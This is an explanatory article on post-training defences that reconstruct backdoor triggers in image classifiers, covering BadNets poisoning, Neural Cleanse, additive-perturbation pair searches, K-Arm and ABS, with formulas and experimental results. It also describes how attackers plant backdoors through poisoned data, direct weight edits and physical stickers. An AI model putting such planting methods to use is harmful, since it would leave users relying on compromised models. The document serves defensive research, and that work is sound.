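# Reverse-engineering defences against backdoors: reconstructing the trigger to repair a trained model

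## What is a backdoor, and why try to reconstruct its trigger?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the rule as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. Some writers call a backdoor a Trojan.

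A reverse-engineering defence tries to find and remove such a rule when the defender has only the finished model. The defender searches for the smallest change to inputs that would work as a trigger, checks whether that change is suspiciously small, and uses it to repair the model. The early methods dealt with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, and the idea is easiest to follow there.

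### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to show the attack on image classifiers. They poisoned the training data, which is still the most common method.

Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign classifier for their tests in *Neural Cleanse*. The classifier sorts colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels into 43 kinds of German road sign, and its training set holds about 35,000 labelled examples. To plant the backdoor, the researchers picked one of the 43 classes at random. They put a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of a tenth of the training images and changed the labels of those images to the chosen class. They then trained the network in the ordinary way.

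Training teaches the network to match the labels, which now follow two patterns. A sign's shape and colours go with its proper class, and a white square in the corner goes with the attacker's chosen class, whatever the sign. The network learns both. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, with a last stage in which the detector can overrule the classifier. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user decides the architecture, but training on poisoned data produces weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with which a single network does both jobs. In a traffic-sign network of their own, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

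The *source class* is the class an input truly belongs to, and the *target class* is the one the attacker wants the model to assign. In the example, every class except the target is a source class. An attacker can also restrict the source classes, for example by training the network to misclassify only stop signs as speed limits. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

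The sign classifier had an attack success rate of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data. On a test set of 12,630 images, the difference is about 40 extra mistakes, which a user cannot notice without a clean model for comparison. Clean images also do not activate the backdoor, however many the user tries, because Wang and colleagues chose as the trigger a square that does not occur naturally in the pictures.

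A backdoor doesn't always reduce a network's accuracy on clean inputs. One of Gu and colleagues' backdoored networks for handwritten digits misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for the version without a backdoor. In their formal model of the attack, the user accepts any network whose accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level, so the attacker has to meet that level and make the trigger work. The results suggest that these goals hardly conflict. The trigger can also be a physical object, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the image digitally. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

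### What the defender has to work with

Someone who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples and remove them, but many users never have it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, give the examples of a firm that pays a third party to do its training, people who use a classifier inside a phone app, and an old system whose training data may no longer exist. Cleaning the data is also not always enough, because an attacker can edit the weights directly. Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that, in November 2026, modifying fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor without retraining.

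Adapting a downloaded model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean Swedish ones. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network adapted from a clean model, the trigger lowered accuracy by only about two and a half points.

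A *post-training defence* is one that such a user can carry out. The defender has the model's weights and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, which need not come from the original training set. For a classifier of dog breeds, an independent collection of dog photographs would do. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) used twenty images per class in its main experiments, which is far too few to train a good replacement model.

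The defender does not have the training data, and does not know what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to. The defender also has no trusted model for the same task to compare with the suspect one. TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, relaxed this last restriction by letting participants learn from example models labelled as clean or backdoored. Xiang and colleagues (2020) call such help unrealistic. They seem right for most users, because anyone able to train trustworthy models for the task would have little need of the suspect one.

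So the clean images hold no clue to the trigger, and any evidence of it is in the weights. Wang and colleagues considered searching the weights directly for odd neurons or statistics, but judged this too hard because nobody has a general method for interpreting what a network's inner layers compute. They also considered scanning incoming images for triggers, but this is difficult because a trigger can have any shape and may be only a few pixels in a corner. Reconstruction avoids both problems. The defender alters the clean images, observes how the model's outputs change, and keeps adjusting the alteration until it makes the model assign the images to a given class.

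Besides revealing a backdoor, a successful reconstruction indicates the target class and gives the defender a pattern for recognising attacks in operation and for repairing the model. Repair matters more when the model is hard to replace. Xiang and colleagues advise discarding a backdoored classifier and getting another from a more trustworthy source, but Wang and colleagues point out that for an unusual task there may be no other source. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) favour repair, arguing that discarding a costly model is often impractical. They judge reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" to detection in the programme's competitions, though one that takes a lot of computing time, and they describe backdoor removal as unsolved.

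### Two ways of putting a trigger into an image

To search for a trigger, a defender needs a description of how the trigger changes an image. Two descriptions cover most of the classical work. In both, *x* is the original image, treated as a table of pixel values, and *x′* is the image with the trigger in it.

An *additive perturbation* adds something to the pixel values:

x′ = clip(x + v)

*v* is a table the same size as the image that gives the amount to add to each pixel. Clipping brings any result outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a pixel at 250 that the trigger raises by 10 becomes 255. An attacker who wants to escape notice keeps *v* small, either as a very faint pattern over the whole picture or as a stronger change to a handful of pixels. Its size is usually measured by the Euclidean (or L2) norm, which is the square root of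 the sum of the squared entries.

A *patch replacement* overwrites part of the image:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × u

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask *m* is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else, and *u* holds the trigger's colours. The first term is zero inside the trigger, so those pixels take their colours from *u*, and the second term is zero outside it, so the other pixels stay unchanged. For the white square on the traffic signs, *m* is 1 at sixteen positions and *u* is white there. The size of a patch is the sum of its mask's entries (the L1 norm), which is 16 here.

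An additive trigger is added to the original pixel values, so the result depends on both, whereas a patch replaces the pixels it covers. Xiang and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that the two can produce the same image, since brightening a few pixels of a black background by a fixed amount has the same effect as pasting a grey patch over them. A defender who does not know which kind of trigger to expect can run both searches. Some triggers fit neither formula. For instance, an attacker can use an object that already occurs in certain photographs, such as a red car, without altering the image.

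### The procedure and the shortcut beneath it

With an embedding formula in hand, the defence runs in four steps.

1. Suppose that one particular class is the attacker's target.
2. Reconstruct the smallest trigger that would send most clean images from other classes into it. The search is a numerical optimisation over *v*, or over *m* and *u*.
3. Repeat this for every class, and test whether any of the reconstructed triggers is anomalous, which usually means far smaller than the rest.
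4. If one is, repair the model with it, for example by retraining briefly on images that carry the reconstructed trigger but have their correct labels.

For the traffic signs, this means 43 reconstructions. If the attacker may have targeted only some source classes, the defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, as Xiang and colleagues did in 2020. With 43 classes, there are 1,806 ordered pairs to search.

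The whole procedure rests on an assumption about what poisoning does to a classifier. Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and normally it takes a substantial change to carry every stop sign, every yield sign and every warning sign across into the speed-limit region. Once the backdoor is there, sixteen white pixels will carry nearly all of them. Write δ(t) for the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into class t, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target class, the assumption is

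δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left half of this line follows almost from logic alone. The attacker's trigger is itself a change that works, so the smallest working change cannot be larger, provided the defender asks for no higher a success rate than the trigger achieves. The right half is an empirical assumption that no comparably small change exists for a class without a backdoor.

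It is not an obvious bet, because neural networks are easy to fool without any backdoor. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honest model gets it wrong. The alteration is made for that one input and generally fails on others, and it needs no tampering with the model. A backdoor trigger works on input after input, and it works because somebody put a rule into the model beforehand. (The phrase "reverse engineering" also turns up in work on adversarial examples: Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, try to recover the alteration from a single altered image, which is a different task.)

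The line between the two is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a clean network misclassify many different images. A pattern that works on many inputs therefore doesn't prove there is a backdoor, and the evidence has to come from the pattern's size. A shared alteration tends to be much larger than an individual one, which supports the bet. In 2022 Xiang and colleagues checked this on six clean two-class classifiers. For each classifier they drew fifty pairs of images from one class and estimated the smallest perturbation that would flip each image alone and the smallest that would flip both. For most pairs, the common perturbation was larger than either individual one. If two images already require a larger perturbation, a whole class should require a still larger one, unless a backdoor supplies one small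 pattern that works for them all. The defence needs a wide gap in size, but the experiment does not show how wide the gap is for a given model.

The gap can close in several ways. If an attacker can use a conspicuous trigger, |T| can be larger. If an attacker plants backdoors for many classes, few normal ones remain for comparison, and Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are uninfected. A model can also learn shortcuts without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a network that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A small change to the input may be enough to produce such a class even in a model with no backdoor, so a test based on size alone may flag it.

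The search may not find the exact pattern the attacker used. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, observe that for a true target class the optimisation can use both the backdoor and the class's ordinary features, while for every other class it can use only that class's features. A pattern that pushes stop signs towards "speed limit" might therefore work partly by resembling part of a speed-limit sign. Because the defender asks for the smallest change that works, the search may also return a trimmed version of the attacker's pattern, or an *alternative trigger*, which looks quite different but activates the same backdoor.

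## How is an additive perturbation reconstructed?

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Revealing Backdoors, Post-Training, in DNN Classifiers*, worked out a search for triggers that an attacker adds to the pixel values. They first posted the method in 2019. It handles one ordered pair of classes at a time. The defender supposes that the attacker wanted images of source class s to come out as target class t, takes the clean images of class s, and looks for the smallest single pattern v that moves most of them into t:

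minimise d(v), subject to (1/N) Σ 1[f(clip(x + v)) = t] ≥ π

The sum runs over the N clean images x of class s. Here f(x) is the class the model assigns to x, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side of the constraint is the fraction of source images that v moves into the target class, and π is the fraction the defender requires (0.8 in most of the experiments). The size d(v) can be the L2 or the L1 norm.

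The same v must work for all these images. If each image could have its own v, the search would return ordinary adversarial examples, whose small size is not evidence of a backdoor.

### From a count to a gradient

The usual way to solve such a problem is to compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel, and move v in the direction that helps most. That fails here because the constraint counts images. A slight change in a pixel usually doesn't move any image across a class boundary, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. When an image does cross, the count jumps, which doesn't give the defender a usable direction either.

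The model's probability for the target class, p_t, does vary smoothly. Xiang and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the count. Theirs is the mean target-class probability:

J(v) = (1/N) Σ p_t(clip(x + v))

The search then runs as follows.

1. Set v = 0 and compute ρ, the fraction of source images that the model already assigns to t.
2. If ρ has reached π, stop and record the size of v.
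3. Otherwise replace v with v + δ∇J(v), where ∇J is the gradient and δ is the step size. Recompute ρ and go back to step 2.

J doesn't penalise a large v, but v stays small because the search starts at zero and stops as soon as v works. An explicit penalty could produce a smaller v, but the defender would have to choose its weight, probably by trial and error. Xiang and colleagues found that early stopping was enough, because detection needs only a clear difference between backdoored pairs and the rest.

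The step size δ affects how close the search comes to the smallest pattern. A very small δ makes the search slow, but a large one can overshoot π by a wide margin in a few steps and produce a pattern much bigger than necessary, which could hide a backdoor.

The method does not require a precise choice of π. If π is very low, a small pattern may satisfy it even for a pair without a backdoor. If π is 1, the search may never finish, since even the attacker's own trigger fails on some images. The implementation therefore stops the search if v reaches a maximum size. When the researchers varied π from 0.4 to 0.9 on 25 backdoored networks, the method always detected at least 20 of them.

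### A three-pixel example

A toy example shows why a backdoored pair gives a small perturbation. Suppose an image has three pixels, the target class's score is a weighted sum of them, and the other classes' scores are fixed. The hardest source image needs 6 more points to change class. In a clean model the weights are (1, 1, 0), so the first two pixels carry the target's ordinary features and the third has no effect. In a backdoored model the weights are (1, 1, 10), because the poisoned training images all had the trigger in the third pixel.

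Adding v raises the score by the weighted sum of v's entries. The shortest v that gains 6 points lies along the weights w themselves:

v = 6w / ‖w‖²

For the clean model, ‖w‖² is 2, so v = (3, 3, 0), which has length 4.24. For the backdoored model, ‖w‖² is 102, so v is about (0.06, 0.06, 0.59), which has length 0.59. The second pattern is about a seventh as long as the first, and the trigger pixel supplies 5.88 of its 6 points.

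The gradient search would find both answers. In this simple model, the gradient of the target probability points along w for every image, so v grows in a straight line from zero and stops at 6 points or just past it. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction during the search and differs between images, so the search may not stop at the smallest pattern that works. The toy model also leaves out the extra size that a shared pattern normally needs, because its score is linear. A given v adds the same number of points to every image, so a pattern that moves the hardest image also moves all the others.

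The two entries of 0.06 come from the target's ordinary features. Using the trigger pixel alone would require (0, 0, 0.60), which is slightly longer, so the search also changes the other two pixels a little. In real networks, ordinary features alone can produce a small pattern for a clean class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes suppressing the class's own features during the search, which pushes the search towards directions where only a trigger could help. In the toy model, that means forbidding movement along (1, 1, 0). The pattern (0, 0, 0.60) still works in the backdoored model, while no pattern works in the clean model.

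### Searching pair by pair

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Xiang and colleagues planted two kinds of trigger. One shifts a single colour channel in each of four randomly chosen pixels by about 77 levels on the 0–255 scale. The other is a chessboard pattern that covers the whole image and brightens every second pixel by little more than one level, too little for people to see even when they look for it. The source class was automobiles. The researchers trained 25 networks with each trigger and gave the defender 100 clean images per class.

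The pair search, followed by a test that fits a Gamma distribution to the reciprocals of the pattern sizes, identified a correct source and target in 23 of the 25 networks for each trigger. At its default settings, Neural Cleanse, which searches for one patch that moves all the other classes at once, found the target in 9 networks for the first trigger and 4 for the second. When the attacker used all nine other classes as sources, both methods found the target in all 25 networks. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from the number of source classes. If the trigger works only on automobiles, a patch that must also move frogs and ships has to be large, so it no longer stands out from the patches found for other classes.

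In practice, a trigger can also affect classes outside its intended source classes. When the attacker planted one only for automobiles, the network often classified triggered images of other classes as the target too. In the two chessboard networks that the search got wrong, it identified the right target class but the wrong source class. The true trigger still caused more than 88% of images from that wrong source class to be classified as the target. A defender who cares only about the target class would count these as successes. An attacker could make the trigger more selective by also adding it to training images from other classes and leaving their labels correct.

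Covering every pair of ten classes takes ninety searches, each using the images of a single source class. If every search took the same number of steps, the total work would equal that of ten searches that each use the images of nine classes. On the four-pixel networks, the pair search took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, because moving nine classes together took more steps. The number of pairs becomes a problem when there are many classes, because it grows with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, has 9,900 pairs.

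The search also needs few clean images. Its detection rate for the four-pixel backdoors exceeded 80% with ten images per class and levelled off above 25 images. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) later presented a more efficient search that likewise makes no assumption about the number of source classes. It detected 56 of 60 attacks on CIFAR-10 with only two clean images per class.

### Classes the model already confuses

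Some pairs of classes give a small pattern even when the model has no backdoor. If a clean model already classifies a tenth of otter images as seals, the search starts at ρ = 0.1 and has to raise ρ by less. The resulting pattern may be small enough to look like a backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a perturbation would have caused the initial confusion, and adding that amount to the measured size. Each step of the search gives a size and the fraction of images moved at that size. The defender fits a curve to these points and extends it back to where the fraction would be zero. Suppose the fraction is 10% at size 0 and rises by ten percentage points for every unit of size, so the search reaches 80% at size 7. The line reaches zero at size −1, so the defender adds 1 to the measured size and gets 8.

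Real curves bend, so the method fits a polynomial, usually of the third degree. It chooses the shift d₀ and the coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ that make the following sum as small as possible, where dₖ and ρₖ are the size and the fraction after step k:

Σₖ [a₁(dₖ + d₀) + a₂(dₖ + d₀)² + a₃(dₖ + d₀)³ − ρₖ]²

The polynomial has no constant term, so it passes through the origin. If the model initially confuses none of the source images with the target, d₀ is zero.

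The correction made a difference on CIFAR-100, where the clean network had an accuracy of only 73.1%. Without it, the test gave that network a p-value of 0.000275, meaning that so small a pattern would be very unlikely in a model without a backdoor. This is a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05. With the correction, the p-value rose to 0.222, while the value for a backdoored network stayed close to zero. On a version of the dataset with fifty classes, the clean network's p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.291. These results rest on one clean and one backdoored network per dataset. The correction also works only when the model visibly confuses the classes. Two classes can lie close together in the model even though it rarely confuses them, and Xiang and colleagues admit that the test could still mistake such a pair for a backdoor.

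### Do other surrogates work better?

The mean probability is a slightly inefficient surrogate, because images the model already assigns to the target class still influence the gradient. One variant averages only over the images not yet assigned to that class. Another leaves out source images that the model misclassifies from the start, since an attacker might also have left them out of the poisoning. On the four-pixel trigger, the first variant detected 23 of the 25 networks and the second detected 24, compared with 23 for the original. All three detected 23 on the chessboard. Measuring the finished patterns by the L1 norm raised the number detected on the four-pixel trigger to 25. With so few networks, a difference of one or two is weak evidence for preferring any of them.

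### How close does the reconstruction come?

In the example that Xiang and colleagues show, the reconstructed four-pixel trigger does not contain all four pixels. The search concentrated on the area around one of them, apparently because that activated the backdoor with the smallest perturbation. The reconstructed chessboard trigger was recognisable.

They then trained 25 networks with a much stronger chessboard, of L2 norm 1.2 instead of 0.2, which a careful viewer can see. The search again recovered chessboards, with an average norm of 0.101, compared with 1.243 for the patterns it found for pairs without a backdoor. Although the attacker's trigger was about as large as an ordinary pair's pattern, the method still detected every backdoor, because a version of the trigger one-twelfth as strong also worked. The defence therefore doesn't need the full chain δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) to hold. It only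 needs the smallest working trigger to be far smaller than the patterns for other classes, however large the attacker's trigger is.

It is unclear how far this extends. A chessboard pattern keeps its shape when it is made fainter, but a backdoor that responds to a pair of glasses or a bird in the sky may need something close to the full object. Xiang and colleagues do not expect the small-perturbation search to catch such triggers, and they developed a separate detector for them in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019).

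### When the defender has the training data

A reconstructed pattern can reveal the target class and still be a poor copy of the trigger. This is a problem in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), where the defender trains the model and wants to find and delete the poisoned images. The defender has the whole training set, but none of its images are known to be clean.

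The method relies on subtracting the trigger from images. A poisoned image is an automobile with the trigger added and the label "truck". Subtracting the trigger recovers the automobile, which the classifier should no longer assign to "truck", but a genuine truck still looks like a truck after a faint pattern is subtracted. Clipping can prevent an exact recovery, but the error at any pixel is never larger than the trigger's greatest change to a pixel.

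The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data, and the classifier acquires the backdoor if there is one. For each pair of classes, the defender then looks for a pattern that moves images labelled s into t when added, and moves images labelled t out of t when subtracted. The surrogate has a term for each:

J(v) = mean over images labelled t of log(1 − p_t(clip(x − v))) + λ × mean over images labelled s of log p_t(clip(x + v))

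The weight λ is normally 1. As before, the search starts at zero and stops when v moves a fraction π of the source images, here 0.95. The 2019 search is in effect the case where λ is so large that only the second term matters. If λ is very small, the search mainly drives genuine trucks out of their class. Once the statistical test has identified a pair, the defender subtracts the pattern from every training image with the target label, deletes the images that leave the class, and retrains on the rest.

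The researchers compared the two searches on six triggers, each with one source class, in the same type of network. The table gives the share of poisoned images that the network no longer assigned to the target class after the researchers subtracted each search's pattern.

| Trigger | 2019 search | Add-and-subtract search |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard over the whole image | 0% | 94.8% |
| Regular grid over the whole image | 63.0% | 97.2% |
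| Small cross | 3.8% | 95.6% |
| Small square | 43.8% | 92.8% |
| Four single pixels | 58.4% | 83.0% |
| Small L shape | 96.0% | 98.6% |

The 2019 search had returned only a patch of the chessboard pattern. A patch is enough to activate the backdoor, but subtracting it leaves most of the chessboard in place. In the earlier experiments, which used a different network and different training settings, the same search had recovered a recognisable chessboard, so the quality of the copy may depend on such details.

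The new search gave better copies, though one reported measure makes them look better than they are. Xiang and colleagues give a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel for the chessboard. The trigger is so faint that a blank estimate would have an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 9 × 10⁻⁵ if the reported figure is a sum over the three colour channels. The subtraction results are better evidence. For the four-pixel trigger, the search recovered only the topmost pixel, but adding that pixel alone to clean images gave an attack success rate of 99.0%, slightly more than the full trigger's 97.0%. The network seems to have learned to respond to that pixel alone. If so, the incomplete copy accurately describes the backdoor.

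The full test on CIFAR-10 used two sizes of network and 18 attacks, which combined the six triggers with one, three or nine source classes. Before the defence, attack success rates ranged from 86.1% to 99.9%. The method detected every attack and raised one false alarm on twelve clean networks. After the defender removed the suspicious images and retrained, no attack succeeded on more than 4.9% of images, and clean accuracy did not fall. Even when the method missed 17% of the poisoned images, the worst case (about 85 out of 500), the trigger then worked on only 3.5% of test images. The method also deleted up to 20.9% of the genuine images in the target class.

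Two older defences try to detect poisoned images by looking for outliers or separate clusters in the network's internal activity. Both defences were given the true target class, but several attacks still succeeded more than 98% of the time after retraining.

Further tests covered one attack on each of four other datasets, including a single altered pixel on small pictures of clothing and a yellow square on German traffic signs that made a network classify warning and stop signs as a 120 km/h limit. Retraining after removal reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% for the pixel and zero for the square. Another test used a trigger that the attacker had optimised on a separate network to make frogs more likely to be classified as "deer" even before any poisoning. It made a clean network misclassify 10.1% of frogs and a backdoored one 92.2%, which fell to 6.7% after the defence.

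Subtraction becomes less reliable as the trigger gets stronger. The method found 97.2% of the poisoned images when the chessboard brightened pixels by 3 levels, but 71.3% at 9 levels. The search stops at the faintest pattern that works, so subtracting that pattern probably leaves enough of a strong trigger to keep the backdoor active. The attack on the traffic signs added a yellow square to the red and green channels, so although the square looks like a patch, subtraction could recover the sign underneath, which it could not do with an opaque sticker.

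## How is a replaced patch reconstructed?

An opaque sticker hides the pixels beneath it, so a defender who wants to reconstruct one has to find where it sits as well as what it looks like. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for both at once. The defender picks a suspected target class t, takes N clean images x from the other classes, and solves

minimise over m and u: (1/N) Σ −log p_t((1 − m) × x + m × u) + λ‖m‖₁

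As before, m is the mask, u holds the patch's colours, and p_t is the model's probability for the target class t. The first term is the classification loss, which is zero when p_t is 1 for every patched image and grows as p_t falls. The second term is the patch size ‖m‖₁ multiplied by a positive weight λ.

### The mask and the weight

A real patch either covers a pixel or leaves it alone, so its mask contains only zeros and ones. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ such masks, far too many to try, and gradient descent can't search them because it needs to change entries by small amounts. Wang and colleagues therefore let each entry take any value between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.3 mixes 30% of the patch's colour with 70% of the original pixel, and the defender can compute how the loss would change if the entry rose to 0.31. To keep the entries in range, the program writes each one as ½(tanh(w)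 + 1), where w can be any number. The mask's size is then no longer the number of pixels it covers. A mask that half-covers 32 pixels has size 16, the same as one that fully covers 16.

The weight λ is the penalty for covering a pixel. With λ = 0.01, fully covering one more pixel improves the objective only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. If λ is too high, the patch shrinks until it stops working. If λ is too low, the patch can spread over most of the image and succeed by resembling the target class. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch moves more than 99% of the clean images into the target class. The additive search avoids this adjustment by starting from zero and stopping early.

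The attacker's own trigger doesn't always meet a 99% threshold. The white square on the traffic signs worked on 97.40% of images, so the smallest patch that meets the threshold could be larger than the square. But Wang and colleagues found that the reconstructed patch was smaller than the planted one in all six backdoored models they tested. They also found that detection depended little on the exact threshold.

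The formula doesn't refer to a backdoor, and the search returns a patch on a clean model too. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the problem is equivalent to finding the smallest *adversarial patch*, a sticker that makes an ordinary model misclassify the images it appears in. The patch has to be universal, meaning that the same sticker works on all the images, and Neural Cleanse uses its size to judge whether it is a planted trigger.

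### How closely do the patches match?

Wang and colleagues compared reconstructed patches with the planted ones in six models. They backdoored four by poisoning the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two came from the inventors of Trojan Attack, a method in which the attacker chooses a few neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network so that they lead to the target class. The last column of the table shows how far the reconstructed and planted patches rely on the same neurons.

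| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed mask | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed patch appeared in the correct corner and looked roughly like the square, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were not white. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared in the wrong part of the image and looked quite different from the original. Yet in all six models the reconstructed patches had attack success rates above 97.5%, slightly higher than those of the original patches.

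A patch can work without resembling the original because the search optimises only for small size and success. If the network responds to twelve of the square's sixteen pixels, the other four add to the penalty, so the search removes them. The network may also have learned a slightly different shape or colour from the one the attacker used. For the Trojan Attack models, Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining a few chosen neurons affects others too, so many different patterns lead to the target class. The search then returns the smallest of these patterns, which is an alternative trigger.

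Measurements of the networks' internal activity support this account. The researchers ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active each was on images with a trigger than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the rest of the layer to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these top neurons was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed patch and 304 with the original. In Trojan Square the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the reconstructed patch activated them less than half as strongly as the original did.

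To check whether the reconstructed patch also relies on neurons that this comparison misses, Wang and colleagues found the top 1% of neurons for each patch separately and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap for the traffic-sign model is 0.89, which means that the two sets share about 94% of their neurons. In Trojan Square they share only about 19%. The reconstructed Trojan Square patch identifies the right target class but is a poor guide to which neurons the attacker's trigger uses, which matters for repairs that remove neurons.

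A single search also returns only one patch. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same traffic-sign class, one run found only one of them.

### The cost of scanning every class

The search has to run once for every class. The YouTube model recognises 1,283 people, and the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, an average of 14.6 seconds per class. For the Trojan Attack models, which are larger and have 2,622 classes, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

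Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping most searches early. After about ten steps, the hundred classes with the smallest patches stayed largely the same from one step to the next. The researchers completed the search only for those hundred and for another hundred chosen at random, which showed how large an ordinary class's patch is. The early steps took 35 minutes and the completed searches took 44, for a total of 1.3 hours. The scan still found the true target.

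For triggers that work on only one source class, the patch search can run separately on each pair of source and target classes, as the additive search can. Wang and colleagues tested this variant on only one such backdoor, in a digit classifier, and detected it. Searching every pair takes more computation, since a model with a thousand classes has 999,000 pairs. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation, but didn't test it.

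Early stopping can also discard the target class. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a 14-class model from the TrojAI competition in which the target's patch was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a scan that kept only the five smallest would have dropped it. They also sampled a hundred backdoored models from each of four rounds of the competition. The target had the smallest patch in only 60–70% of these models after a short initial search, and in about 90% after further searching.

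Their method, K-Arm, never discards a class permanently on the basis of its early patch. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible target class is an "arm", and so is each ordered pair. After two rounds of searching on every arm, the program works on one arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest score:

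score = (first patch size − current patch size) / time spent + 100,000 / current patch size

The first term favours arms whose patches are shrinking quickly, which matters most early on. The second term is only 20 for a patch of size 5,000 but 1,000 for a patch of size 100, so it dominates once a patch becomes small. A target class that starts with a low score can still score highest once the patches for clean classes stop shrinking.

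Giving every arm its first two rounds still takes a lot of computation when there are many arms. Shen and colleagues therefore added a quick screening step based on a side effect of poisoning. The network was trained on many poisoned images that show, say, a stop sign but have the target's label, so it tends to give the target a raised score even on clean stop signs. The screening keeps a class only if its score is consistently among the top quarter. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, this reduced the candidates from all 1,000 classes to 20.

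On seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet models, K-Arm with screening took 224 seconds per model and judged all of them correctly, while Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and judged 71% correctly. An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep the target's score low on clean images. On ten CIFAR-10 models, a moderate version of this countermeasure reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%, which a user might well notice.

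The computation required still limits how researchers use the original search. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, ran Neural Cleanse on only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers made sure these included the true target, which a real defender could not do.

### When the search finds an ordinary feature

A small patch can also work by imitating a class's ordinary features, and the search cannot distinguish such a patch from a backdoor trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. Depending on the search's random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of returning something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of returning a shape that looked like a wing. For the class "deer", which had no backdoor, it returned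 a shape that looked like an antler.

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, instead starts by testing individual neurons inside the network. The defender runs the model on a clean image, then varies one neuron in a layer while holding the others at their observed values, to see how the class scores change. A compromised neuron should raise one class's score sharply whatever the image. ABS therefore takes the smallest rise in each class's score across all the images, so a neuron that helps a class on only some images gets a low value for that class. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these values, which excludes neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes.

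The defender treats the ten highest-ranked neurons as suspects. For each one, the defender searches for a small patch that activates it while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. An ordinary neuron usually shares its inputs with many others, so no patch can activate it alone. If a patch succeeds, the defender tests it on clean images not used in the search.

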